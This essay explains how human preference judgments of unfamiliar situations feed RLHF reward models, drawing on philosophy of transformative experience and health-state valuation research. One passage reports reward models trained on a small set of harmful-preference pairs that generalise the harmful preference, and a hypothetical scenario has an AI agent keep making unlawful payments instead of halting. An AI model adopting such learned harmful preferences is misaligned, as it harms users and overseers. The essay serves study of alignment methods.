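# Eliciting Human Evaluations of Situations No Rater Has Experienced

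## What counts as an unexperienced situation and how judgments of it can be tested

Companies that build AI systems train them partly by paying people to compare two things a system might do, then adjusting the system towards what those people prefer. Some of these comparisons concern *unexperienced situations*, which the person judging them has not lived through. Economists were collecting judgments of such situations before AI companies did. Health economists ask healthy people how bad it would be to go blind, and environmental economists ask households what they would pay to prevent an oil spill. Their work supplies much of the evidence on how far to trust a *hypothetical judgment*, an evaluation of a described, pictured or simulated situation with nothing real at stake.

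For example, a contractor who rates the behaviour of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, might read about a national tax office staffed by ten thousand copies of one agent. One copy finds that the others have spent months paying refunds slightly larger than the law allows. In response A, the copy halts all refunds and alerts a human official. In response B, it keeps paying them and writes a report for the official to read on Monday. No such tax office has ever existed, but the contractor has to choose A or B, and the choice becomes training data.

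### How a rater's choice becomes a model's behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for each. A designer has to write the rule that computes the reward, which is hard to do well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot, for which success is hard to define, and of programs that quit a game early to avoid a penalty. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the written rule with people's reactions. It grew out of work on learning from preferences that two research groups began independently in 2011.

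For language models the procedure usually has three stages, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes in statistical terms. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers written by people. They then show raters pairs of outputs for the same prompt and fit a *reward model*, which predicts how people would rate new behaviour. Developers usually build the reward model by replacing a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the original language model so that its outputs score highly, with a penalty for changing too much.

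The link between a rater's choice and the score is the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a 50% chance of choosing A, a lead of 1 for A gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training searches for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Only differences matter, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change the predictions. No particular reward therefore means "acceptable", and a rater who thinks both responses in the tax office are terrible cannot express that.

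The basic formula also treats all raters as equally dependable. Some versions multiply the difference in reward by a number β, which is high for raters whose choices follow the rewards closely and near zero for raters who choose almost at random. Liu and colleagues describe models in which β varies with the type of prompt, since the same person may be dependable on one topic and erratic on another. This helps when raters are guessing about tax offices run by agents, but not when a rater has a clear but mistaken picture of such an office and chooses accordingly every time.

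A reward model assigns a number to any text, including text about situations that no rater judged. It computes the number from features of the text, using weights learned from the comparisons in its training data. For the tax office, it extrapolates from whatever those comparisons were about, perhaps customer service and homework. The last stage of training makes this extrapolation matter more. Liu and colleagues explain that the optimised system may produce outputs that were "rare or entirely absent" from the rated data, and that good accuracy on that data does not guarantee accuracy on them. Optimisation also favours outputs whose reward the model overestimates. Developers can average several reward models or subtract a penalty where the estimate is uncertain. Both measures make a system more cautious in unfamiliar situations, but neither adds information about what people would want in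 them.

Tests of reward models support this. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, attributes many failures to training data that lack variety, and distinguishes unfamiliar answers, questions and domains. The tax office is probably unfamiliar in all three respects. In *ToolPRMBench* (2026), many reward models that had learned to score steps in mathematics or web navigation struggled to exceed 55% average accuracy on agents that use software tools. Two models built for tool use did better, but their accuracy fell by a relative 20.4% and 13.6% outside their training conditions. A developer may not notice such a gap when the test data match the training data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) fine-tuned strong models on preference labels from weaker ones. The results looked successful on matching test data but did not carry over to other preference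 datasets.

Sometimes a preference carries over to new situations further than anyone intended. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), reward models that learned from only 1,000 training pairs to prefer harmful answers also preferred them for open-ended general questions outside that data. A reward model therefore still scores a new kind of situation when developers have collected no judgments about it, and they have little idea beforehand what the scores will favour.

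### How unfamiliar a situation can be

Many situations that a rater has never experienced are familiar to other people. A healthy thirty-year-old has never been on dialysis, but many people have, and a researcher can ask them what it is like.

Nobody has lived through a month without electricity across the whole of Europe, but people are familiar with parts of it, such as blackouts, hospital generators and empty shops. To judge the whole situation, they have to combine those parts and scale them up. This can go wrong because the thirtieth day without power differs from the first.

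In other cases, familiar values may not determine how to judge a situation, even for someone who has all the facts. Suppose an AI system that runs as ten thousand copies asks its owner not to delete any of them. Rules about killing and rules about property both seem relevant to the request, but people developed both for a world in which nobody could restore a person from a backup. Philosophers dispute whether human values extend to such cases.

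The power failure and the request from the copies are both *strict* cases, since nobody has lived through either. The tax office case is also strict, and it falls somewhere between them because it combines familiar matters (overpayment, auditing and reporting a colleague) with the new question of whether one copy of an agent can serve as an independent check on 9,999 others. A rater might answer without noticing the new question.

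### What the rater is being asked

A choice between A and B does not show which question the rater answered. One contractor may prefer B because halted refunds will probably leave some families short of rent, which is a judgment of how likely an outcome is. Another may think a week without refunds would be worse than a week of small overpayments, which is a judgment of how good or bad an outcome would be. A third may believe an agent should never stop a public service without permission. All three choose B, so the reward model receives three identical labels. If it later turns out that families can wait a week without hardship, the first contractor's label should change and the third's should not, but the data does not show which reason led to which label.

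People answer differently when the question changes. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) used four simple codes written for the study: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and a policy for forum comments. The researchers collected 2,000 images or short texts for each code, and twenty people labelled every item under each of two conditions. One group said only whether certain features were present (is this dog large?), and the researchers then applied the rule mechanically to those labels. The other group read the rule and judged whether the item broke it. The first method found more violations under all four codes, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and by less than 8 for clothing and comments. The gap persisted when the researchers told the first group what setting the rule was for, and models trained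 on the factual labels also found too many violations.

Dogs and school lunches are very familiar, so the experiment doesn't show how large the gap would be in an unfamiliar setting. It does undermine the practice of asking raters for facts and then deriving the verdict from their answers.

The three questions also call for different evidence. A forecast can be checked against whether the event happens. A judgment of how good or bad a situation would be can be compared with reports from people who later live through it. No event can settle what an agent ought to have done, so the nearest thing to a test is whether people still hold their view after they have learned more and heard the objections.

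### Stable answers and correct answers

A judgment's stability is easy to confuse with its validity. *Stability* is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again later. *Validity* is how well the judgment matches what the researcher wants to measure, such as later experience, real behaviour or considered values. The *criterion* is the independent fact a researcher uses to check validity.

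Suppose someone who has never been to Antarctica rates a winter at a research station there at 20 out of 100, and gives the same rating six months later. They then spend a winter at the station and rate it at 70 every week. Their two predictions were consistent, but both were 50 points too low. Bishop and Boyle (2018), in *Reliability and Validity in Nonmarket Valuation*, illustrate this kind of error with an archer whose arrows land close together but some way from the bull's-eye.

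They also point out that an estimate plus its error equals the true value, and that the error has two parts, one from chance in who was sampled and one from the method of asking. A larger sample shrinks only the part due to chance. If ten thousand raters all wrongly picture the tax office as a room of tireless clerks, their average will be very precise but will still reflect that mistake.

AI developers seldom measure either property directly. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 papers on the quality of human labels and interviewed ten members of labelling teams. They found that teams often rely on agreement between raters as their main sign of quality, although raters can agree because they misread the instructions in the same way. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two people scored 160 machine-written scenarios for testing AI agents, partly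 on how realistic the role, task, pressure and consequences were. Their pass-or-fail verdicts matched on 147 scenarios (91.9%). This is useful evidence that the two applied similar standards, but weak evidence that the scenarios resemble places where agents will work, because two people with the same wrong idea of such places would also agree.

When a criterion exists, checking judgments against it is a better test than any amount of agreement among raters. Economists, for example, compare what people say they would pay with what other people pay in cash for the same thing. But Bishop and Boyle point out that cash experiments also have flaws, and that nobody would need the survey if the better measure were cheap and always available. In a strict case, no criterion exists when the developer trains the model.

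### Checks that need no criterion

Researchers can still check whether answers behave as a settled opinion would, most simply by asking again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for repeated items in a public dataset of ratings and found one person who had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. The most likely explanation is that the person had no opinion about it. The timing of the second round matters because people may remember their answers after a week, and their circumstances may have changed after three years. Very noisy answers can even pass the check, because the noise hides any difference between the two rounds.

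Rewording a request can also reveal other faults in people's judgments. In a second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues compared requests that they judged to be equivalent in meaning. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 such comparisons. This check assumes that the two wordings mean the same thing. A sceptic could attribute a gap of 20 points to a difference in meaning, but hardly a gap of 100. Large gaps suggest that people formed the preference while answering. Researchers can also test for this by changing the order of the options.

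A *scope test* varies the size of what is at stake. If the agents overpaid by a thousand euros in one version and by ten million in another, a rater who calls both equally bad has probably not grasped the amounts. But the same answer would be reasonable if the rater had been asked what the agent ought to do and objects to any unlawful payment, so the test works only when the question is clear. Passing the test shows that a rater's answers change in the right direction, but not whether they change enough.

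Finally, researchers can ask the same question using two methods and see whether the answers match. This tests *convergent validity*, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) defines as correlation with other measurements of the same thing. However, two methods can share a bias, and when they disagree, the comparison does not show which one is wrong.

These checks are better at exposing bad judgments than at confirming good ones. The person who misjudged the Antarctic winter could pass them all by giving the same score when the question was reworded, a lower score to a longer winter, and a similar score after watching a film about the station.

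The methods for collecting such judgments differ mainly in how much of the situation they supply. A *vignette* is a short written description whose details the researcher varies to see which ones change people's answers. In imagined-experience studies, people picture themselves living with something, such as an illness, and rate what that life would be like. Simulations supply more of the situation by letting people see it, and often act in it, on a screen, in a headset or in a role-played crisis. In scenario planning, a group works through several detailed futures and decides what it would do in each. Deliberative panels bring ordinary citizens together to read balanced briefings, question experts and argue with one another before giving an opinion.

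## The argument that untried experiences cannot be valued in advance

Longer vignettes and better simulations can improve a hypothetical judgment only if words or images can convey what the rater needs to know. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some experiences they cannot. In her best-known example, which she describes in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019), Dracula gives someone a single chance to become a vampire. This person has already toured castles in Romania and talked to vampires, who all recommend the life. One of them is a friend who was disgusted by the thought of drinking blood before becoming a vampire. The friend is now happy, and says that nobody can understand the value of being a vampire without becoming one. The person knows as much about being a vampire as any human can, but still doesn't know what it would be like.

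The argument behind the story has four steps:

1. Some experiences are of a kind that people must have in order to know what they are like.
2. How good such an experience would be for someone depends partly on what it is like.
3. So a person who hasn't had the experience cannot work out its value by imagining it.
4. Some of these experiences also change people's core preferences, so the person who chooses and the person who lives with the result judge it by different standards.

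Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone what that kind of experience is like, and *personally transformative* if it changes a core preference or the way they define themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a first taste of Vegemite, which teaches someone a new flavour but probably doesn't change their values. A *transformative experience* is transformative in both ways, and Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. The two changes are often connected, because learning what it is like to be attached to a child can alter what a parent wants from life.

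The argument matters for decisions because standard decision theory needs a value for each possible outcome. An option's score is the sum of those values, each weighted by the outcome's probability. Suppose someone rates life without children at 60 out of 100 and gives parenthood a 70% chance of going well. If a good outcome is worth 80 and a bad one 20, parenthood scores 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62, and this person should have a child. If the good outcome is worth only 75, the score is 58.5 and they shouldn't. On Paul's view, a childless person cannot work out whether the good outcome is worth 80 or 75 by imagining life as a parent. Statistics about other parents may help them estimate the probability that parenthood goes well, but don't show what being a parent would be like for them.

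### Similar experiences, imagination and testimony

The claim that some experiences have to be lived to be known draws on older work about colour. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has read everything about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Many people think Mary would still learn something on first seeing red. Paul extends the point to complicated experiences such as love and parenthood, in which sensations mix with beliefs and desires. More philosophers dispute this extension than dispute the claim about colour.

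Elizabeth Harman objects that people can get evidence about parenthood from related experiences, such as raising a much younger sibling or watching a close friend become a parent. Meena Krishnamurthy similarly argues that babysitting, or even bringing up a cat, shares elements with parenting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replies that Harman may have known what parenthood would be like, but if so, it was not transformative for her, because the transformation had come earlier. This reply protects the argument but narrows it, because parenthood is then unknowable in advance only for people with certain histories. A researcher would have to find out what each rater had already lived through, and could improve the judgments by recruiting people who had experienced something close to the situation.

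Nathaniel Sharadin starts instead from parts of parenthood that an outsider can observe. New parents typically lose sleep and money, and many childless people know how it feels to be short of both, so they can build a picture of parenthood from these pieces. But the pieces may feel different in combination. Someone who has lost a night's sleep only before an exam may overestimate or underestimate how bad it is to lose as much sleep with a sick baby.

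People seem to reason from the most similar thing they know. The encyclopedia describes work by Zimmerman and Ullman (2020), who modelled how people decide whether to try something unfamiliar. Someone who has never seen a yellow grape can guess its taste from green and red ones, and can sensibly decide to eat it. Such guesses are less reliable when the new experience is less like familiar ones. A person born blind who is considering an operation to gain sight has no similar experience to reason from, and the encyclopedia treats gaining or losing a sense as the hardest case for Paul's critics.

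Amy Kind accepts that people often don't know what an experience will be like but blames limited imagination. Most people can imagine babysitting for the first time, and Kind thinks someone with a good enough imagination could scale this up, step by step, to being a parent. Imagining parenthood would then be a harder task of the same kind. Nomy Arpaly also blames imagination, but more harshly. People overlook details, such as that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach, and they trust their imaginations too much. A depressed person's relatives may refuse to believe what they are told about depression because they are sure they can imagine it.

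Paul addressed imagination in *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), though she was answering another philosopher, Jenann Ismael. She agrees that people can train their imaginations and that novels and documentaries teach them a good deal, but holds that there is a wall between observing an experience and having it. She suggests that anyone who doubts this try telling a Vietnam veteran that they know what the fighting was like because they have seen a graphic film about it. The veteran would surely object, which shows that the film leaves something out, as Kind can accept, but not that a better film, or a viewer with some experience of danger, would get no closer. This matters to anyone designing a simulation, because trying to shrink the gap is worthwhile only if it is one of degree.

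Arpaly's diagnosis and Paul's lead to some of the same advice. If people overrate their own imaginations, a researcher should give them details they would not have thought of and reports from people who have had the experience. Paul also recommends giving more weight to other people's testimony than imagination alone would support.

Sarah Moss defends Paul's claim by pointing to a limit of testimony. Suppose half of all women who have given birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who declined an epidural, an injection for pain relief, say the same. A pregnant woman might conclude from the overall figure that her own chance is 50%. But if a fifth of the women declined, the rate among the rest was 60%, so the overall figure describes neither group. A woman who plans to decline an epidural cannot use it, and neither can a woman who is unsure what she will do. Moss argues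 that people facing a transformative experience often can't rule out that they belong to such an exceptional group, and therefore don't know even the probabilities.

This is a demanding standard for knowledge. A patient with a newly diagnosed disease may also belong to an unidentified group with unusual prospects, but still does better to consult the survival rate than to ignore it. Moss's point is a stronger objection when researchers apply one population's testimony to another. For example, reports from people who chose an experience may be weak evidence about people who would have it forced on them.

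### Valuing an experience without knowing what it is like

The second step of Paul's argument links an experience's value to what it is like. Several critics reply that someone can know the value without knowing what the experience is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) in which everyone who looks into a certain box enjoys it, but nobody can describe what they saw. A newcomer can still rationally look inside. Rachel McKinnon considers a trans person whose present life is bad enough to carry a risk of suicide. They can rationally decide to transition without knowing exactly what life afterwards will be like, because the alternative is so bad.

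Paul largely grants the point about value. She writes that expert advice can fill the gap in the calculation by giving people information about values that they cannot get for themselves. A doctor can tell a man blind from birth that green will be his favourite colour if he gains sight, although this does not teach him what green looks like. She objects that a person who relies on such advice is not choosing based on what the life would be like, and that an authentic choice about one's own life requires more than following a forecast of happiness. Part of the reason is that the man may find his way around less well after the operation and his relationships may change, and he may want to understand what he is accepting those drawbacks for.

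A rater who scores a situation for a training dataset isn't choosing a life for themselves, so the demand for authenticity has much less force. If the task is to estimate how good or bad an outcome is for the people in it, a number taken from those people will usually be better than one the rater imagined. A developer could collect that number from them directly.

That answer works only if someone has looked in the box. Billions of people have experienced parenthood, but in a strict case nobody has had the experience, so Paul's argument is harder to avoid. Raters can then reason only from similar experiences, and they cannot learn how similar those experiences are to the new one.

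### When the experience changes the judge

Testimony from people who have lived through an experience may also reflect standards that the experience gave them. In Paul's vampire example, vampires are happy to be vampires, but the bite gave them a vampire's preferences. Paul compares this with a frontal lobotomy. Even if everyone who had one seemed content afterwards, most people wouldn't treat that contentment as a reason to have the operation, because the operation produced it.

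Later experience is a limited test of earlier evaluations, because an experience can change the standards people judge it by. It works for a prediction such as "I would be miserable at a research station" if a winter there leaves the person's standards roughly as they were. If an experience makes people approve of it, their approval confirms a forecast of how they would feel, but does not settle whether they were wrong to object beforehand. Suppose that people dread living with an AI companion that handles all their friendships, but no longer object after a year with one. Their ratings would be the same whether they had discovered that it is harmless or had stopped caring about something that mattered.

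Richard Pettigrew proposes a way to make decisions despite such changes. He would first estimate how preferences are likely to change, using data on people who have had the experience, and then score each option by a weighted average of how a person's past, present and future selves value it. In a simplified version with only present and future selves, suppose someone now values a vampire's life at 10 and a human life at 70. They would value the vampire's life at 90 after becoming a vampire, and would still value a human life at 70 if they stayed human. With equal weights, the vampire's life scores 50 and the human life 70. The vampire's life scores higher only if the future self has more than three quarters of the weight.

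The calculation is simple, but somebody has to choose the weights, and in this case the weights determine the answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future self like a separate individual with a vote, and that he needs to compare the strength of preferences across selves. A vampire's 90 and a human's 70 may not be on the same scale. Research on how people with disabilities rate their own lives suggests that such comparisons are hard even in ordinary cases.

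Paul suggests that people can still make transformative choices rationally by asking whether they want to discover who they would become. Someone can rationally turn down parenthood because they prefer to remain as they are, even if they would have been happier as a parent. Such a preference is a sensible basis for a personal decision, but it gives a researcher little help in measuring how good the outcome would be.

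### Asking a better-informed self

An older proposal replaces the actual person with an improved one. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. A man who avoids all dogs because one bit him as a child might lose the aversion through such exposure. In Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986), the improved self acts as an adviser. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, and Railton takes this to show what is good for him.

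The adviser is easy to accept when the missing information is a medical fact, but much harder to accept when the adviser must know what many different lives are like. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), considers how anyone could acquire that knowledge. Written reports are not enough, for much the same reason that Paul later gave. Living the lives one after another doesn't work either, because each life changes how the next is experienced. For example, growing up Amish may partly involve not knowing what other lives are available, and an adviser who has just lived as a film star can't experience that. The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubts that someone who suddenly had all these memories would have a single settled outlook from which to compare the lives.

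Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) adds that a person's character shapes what they learn from an experience. Someone who thrives on competition and someone who hates it would learn different things from a year on a trading floor. The judge would need incompatible traits to appreciate every life fully. Even if such a judge could exist, it might differ so much from the actual person that its preferences would have no authority over that person's life.

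These objections are strongest against attempts to rank every possible life. A narrower comparison may require much less experience. Some dialysis patients have been treated both at home and in hospital, and can compare the two without having experienced other kinds of life. The order of treatment may still affect their answers, but a researcher can check for this by also asking patients who had the treatments in the opposite order.

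The idea of an improved judge has reappeared in work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people want. In two 2018 posts summarised in Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, Wei Dai proposed that AI systems might learn from idealised people living in safe, familiar surroundings with their basic needs met, for instance as software copies of human brains in a virtual environment. If real people's values became corrupted, the AI system would follow the idealised people's values instead. Shah objected that he would often trust real people "with skin in the game" over idealised people reasoning about a situation from afar.

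Dai replied that the idealised people could choose to have an unfamiliar experience once they had worked out how to do so safely, whereas real people often have to face new situations before they are ready. Shah accepted this and withdrew the objection. He still saw a problem, because an idealised person would probably decline to be waterboarded, even if knowing what it is like mattered for deciding what should happen to real people.

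Dai's reply answers the simplest objection, that the judge is ignorant, but it doesn't solve Paul's problem. The judge still has to decide whether to have the experience before knowing what it is like, and may have different preferences afterwards. If the judge tries several such experiences, Sobel's question about their order also applies. Running many copies of the same person through different experiences and comparing their verdicts could address some of these problems, but someone would still have to decide which copies to believe.

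### Judgments about what ought to be done

Paul's argument applies much less to judgments about what someone ought to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can be appropriate to choose without considering what the outcomes will be like, for example when the stakes are moral. A rater who thinks an AI agent should never stop a public service without permission does not need to know how it feels to work in the tax office, or whether it feels like anything to be the agent.

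Many questions combine the two. Suppose a company wants to sell implants that let married couples share memories. Raters can judge now whether the company should be allowed to hide the risks from buyers, since the objection to deceiving people does not depend on what shared memory is like. They are much less able to judge how bad it would be to receive a spouse's memories of a bereavement. Whether a government should ban the implants depends partly on how bad such experiences would be, so a verdict on the ban is subject to some of the same uncertainty. A developer who asks only "should this be legal?" will not learn how much of the answer rests on a guess about the experience.

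Dai raises a separate doubt that does extend to moral judgments. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and he sees no reason to expect human values to be different. They may make sense only in a small region of possible situations and give nearly random answers outside it. He asks readers to imagine that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May the player shut it down? Does it matter if the player saves the game first but never intends to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in another copy on the same computer? Leaving the game running also carries a risk, because if the creatures don't matter, it could waste resources that might do good elsewhere.

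Shah agrees that quick, intuitive value judgments would probably go badly wrong in conditions unlike today's. He thinks explicit reasoning may do better, because it has already worked in environments very different from those in which humans evolved, and because people can notice when a case is strange and slow down. Dai answers that reasoning can be wrong for a long time, that some false arguments are extremely persuasive, and that intuition and reasoning can err in the same direction.

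Explicit reasoning has an impressive record, but much of it comes from subjects where mistakes have visible consequences. An engineer who miscalculates the load on a bridge may see it collapse. Shah made the point about probabilities, and it supports trusting careful forecasts about new situations more than careful verdicts about what is right in them. People have changed their moral views through argument, on slavery for example, but in that case they had the testimony of enslaved people to argue from. The player deciding about the game has no comparable evidence that the creatures feel anything.

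Another participant in the discussion questioned whether values could be wrong in this way. They argued that if a person's values are the standard, there is no outside standard by which to call that person's verdict on an alien situation mistaken. They also expected to feel indifferent between two alien situations rather than rank them at random. Dai conceded part of this. He suggested that people apply their values to a mental model of a situation, and that they can't evaluate a situation too strange for them to model. He still thought philosophical reasoning might show that some ways of extending values are less arbitrary than others.

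Asking raters the same question again would help distinguish indifference from an arbitrary ranking, since indifferent raters would probably waver, while a rater whose values extend to the situation in an arbitrary but fixed way could choose A every time.

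## Healthy people rating illnesses they have never had

Researchers can compare how raters imagine blindness, arthritis or depression with the reports of people who have had these conditions. They can't do this for a tax office run by agents, because nobody has dealt with one. The comparison matters for illness because health systems act on imagined ratings. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments are worth their cost. NICE's *Better data for better decisions* explains that the values it relies on come from asking members of the public to judge different states of health, whether or not they have experienced them.

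### How an imagined illness becomes a number

People in these surveys usually judge short descriptions of health rather than named diseases. The descriptions come from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version allows three answers in each area (no problems, some problems or extreme problems), which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible states. The newer version allows five answers, which gives 3,125.

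Most countries that have produced values for these states used the *time trade-off*, which works as follows:

1. An interviewer describes a state and asks the person to imagine living in it for ten years and then dying.
2. The interviewer offers a shorter life in full health instead.
3. The interviewer lengthens or shortens the healthy life until the person cannot choose between the two.
4. The researcher divides the number of healthy years by ten.

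Wiedermann and Frick (2014), in *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*, give the example of someone who finds ten years with frequent headaches exactly as good as seven years without them. For this person, life with the headaches has a value of 7 / 10 = 0.7, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0.

People consider some health states worse than death. For these states, the interviewer asks them to choose between dying now and living ten more years that start in the bad state and end in full health. Suppose someone is indifferent between the two when six bad years come before four good ones. The four good years cancel the six bad ones, so each bad year has a value of −4/6, or about −0.67. Researchers often rescale negative values so that none falls below −1, which changes this one to −0.4.

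No survey covers all 3,125 states. Researchers ask about a selection and fit a formula, called a *value set*, that predicts the rest, much as a reward model scores text that nobody rated. The formula's details can matter a great deal. For example, the older British value set, made for a version with 243 states, subtracts an extra 0.269 from any state with an extreme problem in any area. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) points out that this affects 211 of them. That value set is based on judgments collected in the early 1990s, which NICE concluded were unlikely to reflect what people now think about health. NICE switched on 27 August 2026 to values from 1,200 adults across the UK, according to *EQ-5D population norms for England*.

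### What a gap does to a treatment's benefit

Multiplying years of life by their value gives *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs. Suppose the public values a state at 0.5 and patients value it at 0.7. A treatment that restores people in this state to full health for ten years gains 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5 QALYs on the public's value and 3 on the patients'. If it costs £60,000, each QALY costs £12,000 on the public's value and £20,000 on the patients'. A treatment that keeps people alive for ten extra years but leaves them in the state gains 5 QALYs on the public's value and 7 on the patients'. Using the patients' higher value therefore favours treatments that extend life in the state over treatments that cure it.

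Hip replacement shows the first effect. In *The impact of preoperative patient characteristics on the cost-effectiveness*, Vogl, Wilkesmann and colleagues (2014) had 292 patients at a Munich hospital fill in the EQ-5D before the operation and six months after it. Using British values, which came from people rating imagined states, the average lifetime gain was 5.95 QALYs. Using German values, which came from people rating their own health, the same answers gave 4.05. The gap was widest for the 14 patients with the worst hips, whose scores rose from 0.04 before surgery to 0.81 after it with the British values, and from 0.34 to 0.72 with the German ones. The operation was good value for money with either set, but a more expensive treatment might not have been.

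This comparison is confounded by method, because the British values came from time trade-offs and the German ones from a rating scale. *Concordance among Swedish, German, Danish, and UK EQ-5D-3L Value Sets* (Teni, Rolfson and colleagues, 2021) applied eight value sets to the records of 73,523 Swedish hip patients. The British time trade-off values showed the largest gain from surgery, and the Swedish time trade-off values, which rest on people's valuations of their own health, showed the smallest. Nationality is probably not the main reason for this difference, because sets that differed only by country agreed closely. The worst possible state has a value of 0.34 in the Swedish set, according to *Predictive ability of the American Society of Anaesthesiologists physical status classification system*, and −0.594 in the British one.

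NICE's recent switch had similar effects, although both its old and new values came from the public. The new values are mostly higher and closer together. When Biz and colleagues recalculated 39 past decisions, the median gain in QALYs rose by 13.7% for cancer drugs and fell by 37.0% for drugs that treat other conditions without extending life. NICE cautions that the second figure comes from only ten appraisals, and that most of these drugs had very small gains to begin with.

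### Whether patients and the public disagree

Two meta-analyses reached different results. *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences* (Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues, 2006) combined 78 estimates from 33 articles and found an average difference of almost exactly zero between patients' values and the public's. *Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) combined 40 comparisons from 30 studies and found that patients gave higher values by 0.20 standard deviations. Peeters suspects that the earlier analysis treated several results from the same people as independent. The later analysis could also draw on newer studies.

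A difference of 0.20 is small, but it averages two kinds of comparison. When patients rated a written description, as the public did, the difference was only 0.14. When they rated their own health, it was 0.67. The time trade-off studies showed the same pattern, with patients' values 0.02 higher for described states and 0.24 higher for their own. Only six studies had patients rate their own health, three of them with the time trade-off, and the contrast was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. Still, it suggests that much of the disagreement arises because patients are rating their own health while the public is rating a description, rather than because the two groups judge the same description differently.

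How people are asked also affects how much patients' ratings differ from the public's. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, gave 17 described states to 48 people with newly diagnosed cancer, 27 with rheumatoid arthritis and 212 members of the Dutch public. Everyone ranked the states, placed them all on one scale, and then valued them one at a time with the time trade-off. The three groups' rankings were very similar, and their positions on the scale differed only moderately. With the time trade-off, patients gave almost every state a higher value than the public did. Adjusted for the state being judged, the arthritis patients' values were 0.12 higher than the public's and the cancer patients' were 0.07 higher.

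Krabbe and colleagues blame the method, because a trade-off measures how people feel about losing years of life as well as about the illness. The patients were about 20 years older than the public on average, and a 64-year-old may see a life that ends in ten years differently from a 44-year-old. Krabbe and colleagues conclude that the public can stand in for patients if researchers have people compare many states side by side. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because both groups were imagining most of the states described and could have been wrong in the same way. Of the 48 cancer patients, 19 reported no problems in any of the five areas, and none of the 75 patients was in the worst state.

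Patients sometimes give lower values than the public does. In Rowen, Mulhern and colleagues (2015), *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values*, 71 people with mild dementia gave lower values than 78 members of the public to all eight states they judged. Patients valued the worst state at −0.02 on average, and the public valued it at 0.19. Carers, who valued a slightly different set of states, put the worst at 0.05, while the public put it at 0.37. The public did not know that the descriptions were about dementia, so part of the gap may come from what patients and carers knew or feared about the disease. Interviewers doubted that 13% of the patients had understood the task, but excluding these patients made no real difference to the results.

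In *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation*, Powell, Karimi and colleagues (2022) report from their own earlier data that the public, compared with patients, overestimated how much problems with walking and self-care damage people's lives and underestimated the damage from anxiety and depression. In a survey of about 45,000 Swedes who valued their own health, anxiety and depression lowered the values more than any other problem. Because overestimates and underestimates cancel out, the public's average error across all illnesses can be close to zero even if it is badly wrong about many of them.

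### Why imagined and experienced illness differ

One explanation is that the descriptions leave too much out, so a member of the public and a patient may read the same card and picture different lives. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* (Brazier, Rowen and colleagues, 2017) mentions a patient with a spinal cord injury who took a question about walking to include moving about in a wheelchair. In one of Powell and colleagues' discussion groups, one participant thought "moderately anxious" meant extremely anxious and another thought it meant not very anxious at all.

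Jansen, Stiggelbout and colleagues (2000) tested this explanation in *Unstable Preferences* by following women with early breast cancer through radiotherapy. Before, during and after treatment, the women valued a written description of life during radiotherapy and their own current health. Their valuation of the description stayed much the same, but during treatment they valued their own health more highly than the description. If the experience had changed their values, their valuation of the description should have changed. It seems more likely that the description did not match their actual experience.

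A second explanation is that healthy people attend to what an illness takes away. Someone who imagines being blind thinks about not seeing, but a blind person spends much of the day thinking about work, lunch or an argument with a sister. Healthy people may also picture the moment of becoming ill. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020), a review of the arguments about patients' and the public's values, describes this as concentrating on the worst effects and the earliest ones, which are the same in sudden blindness.

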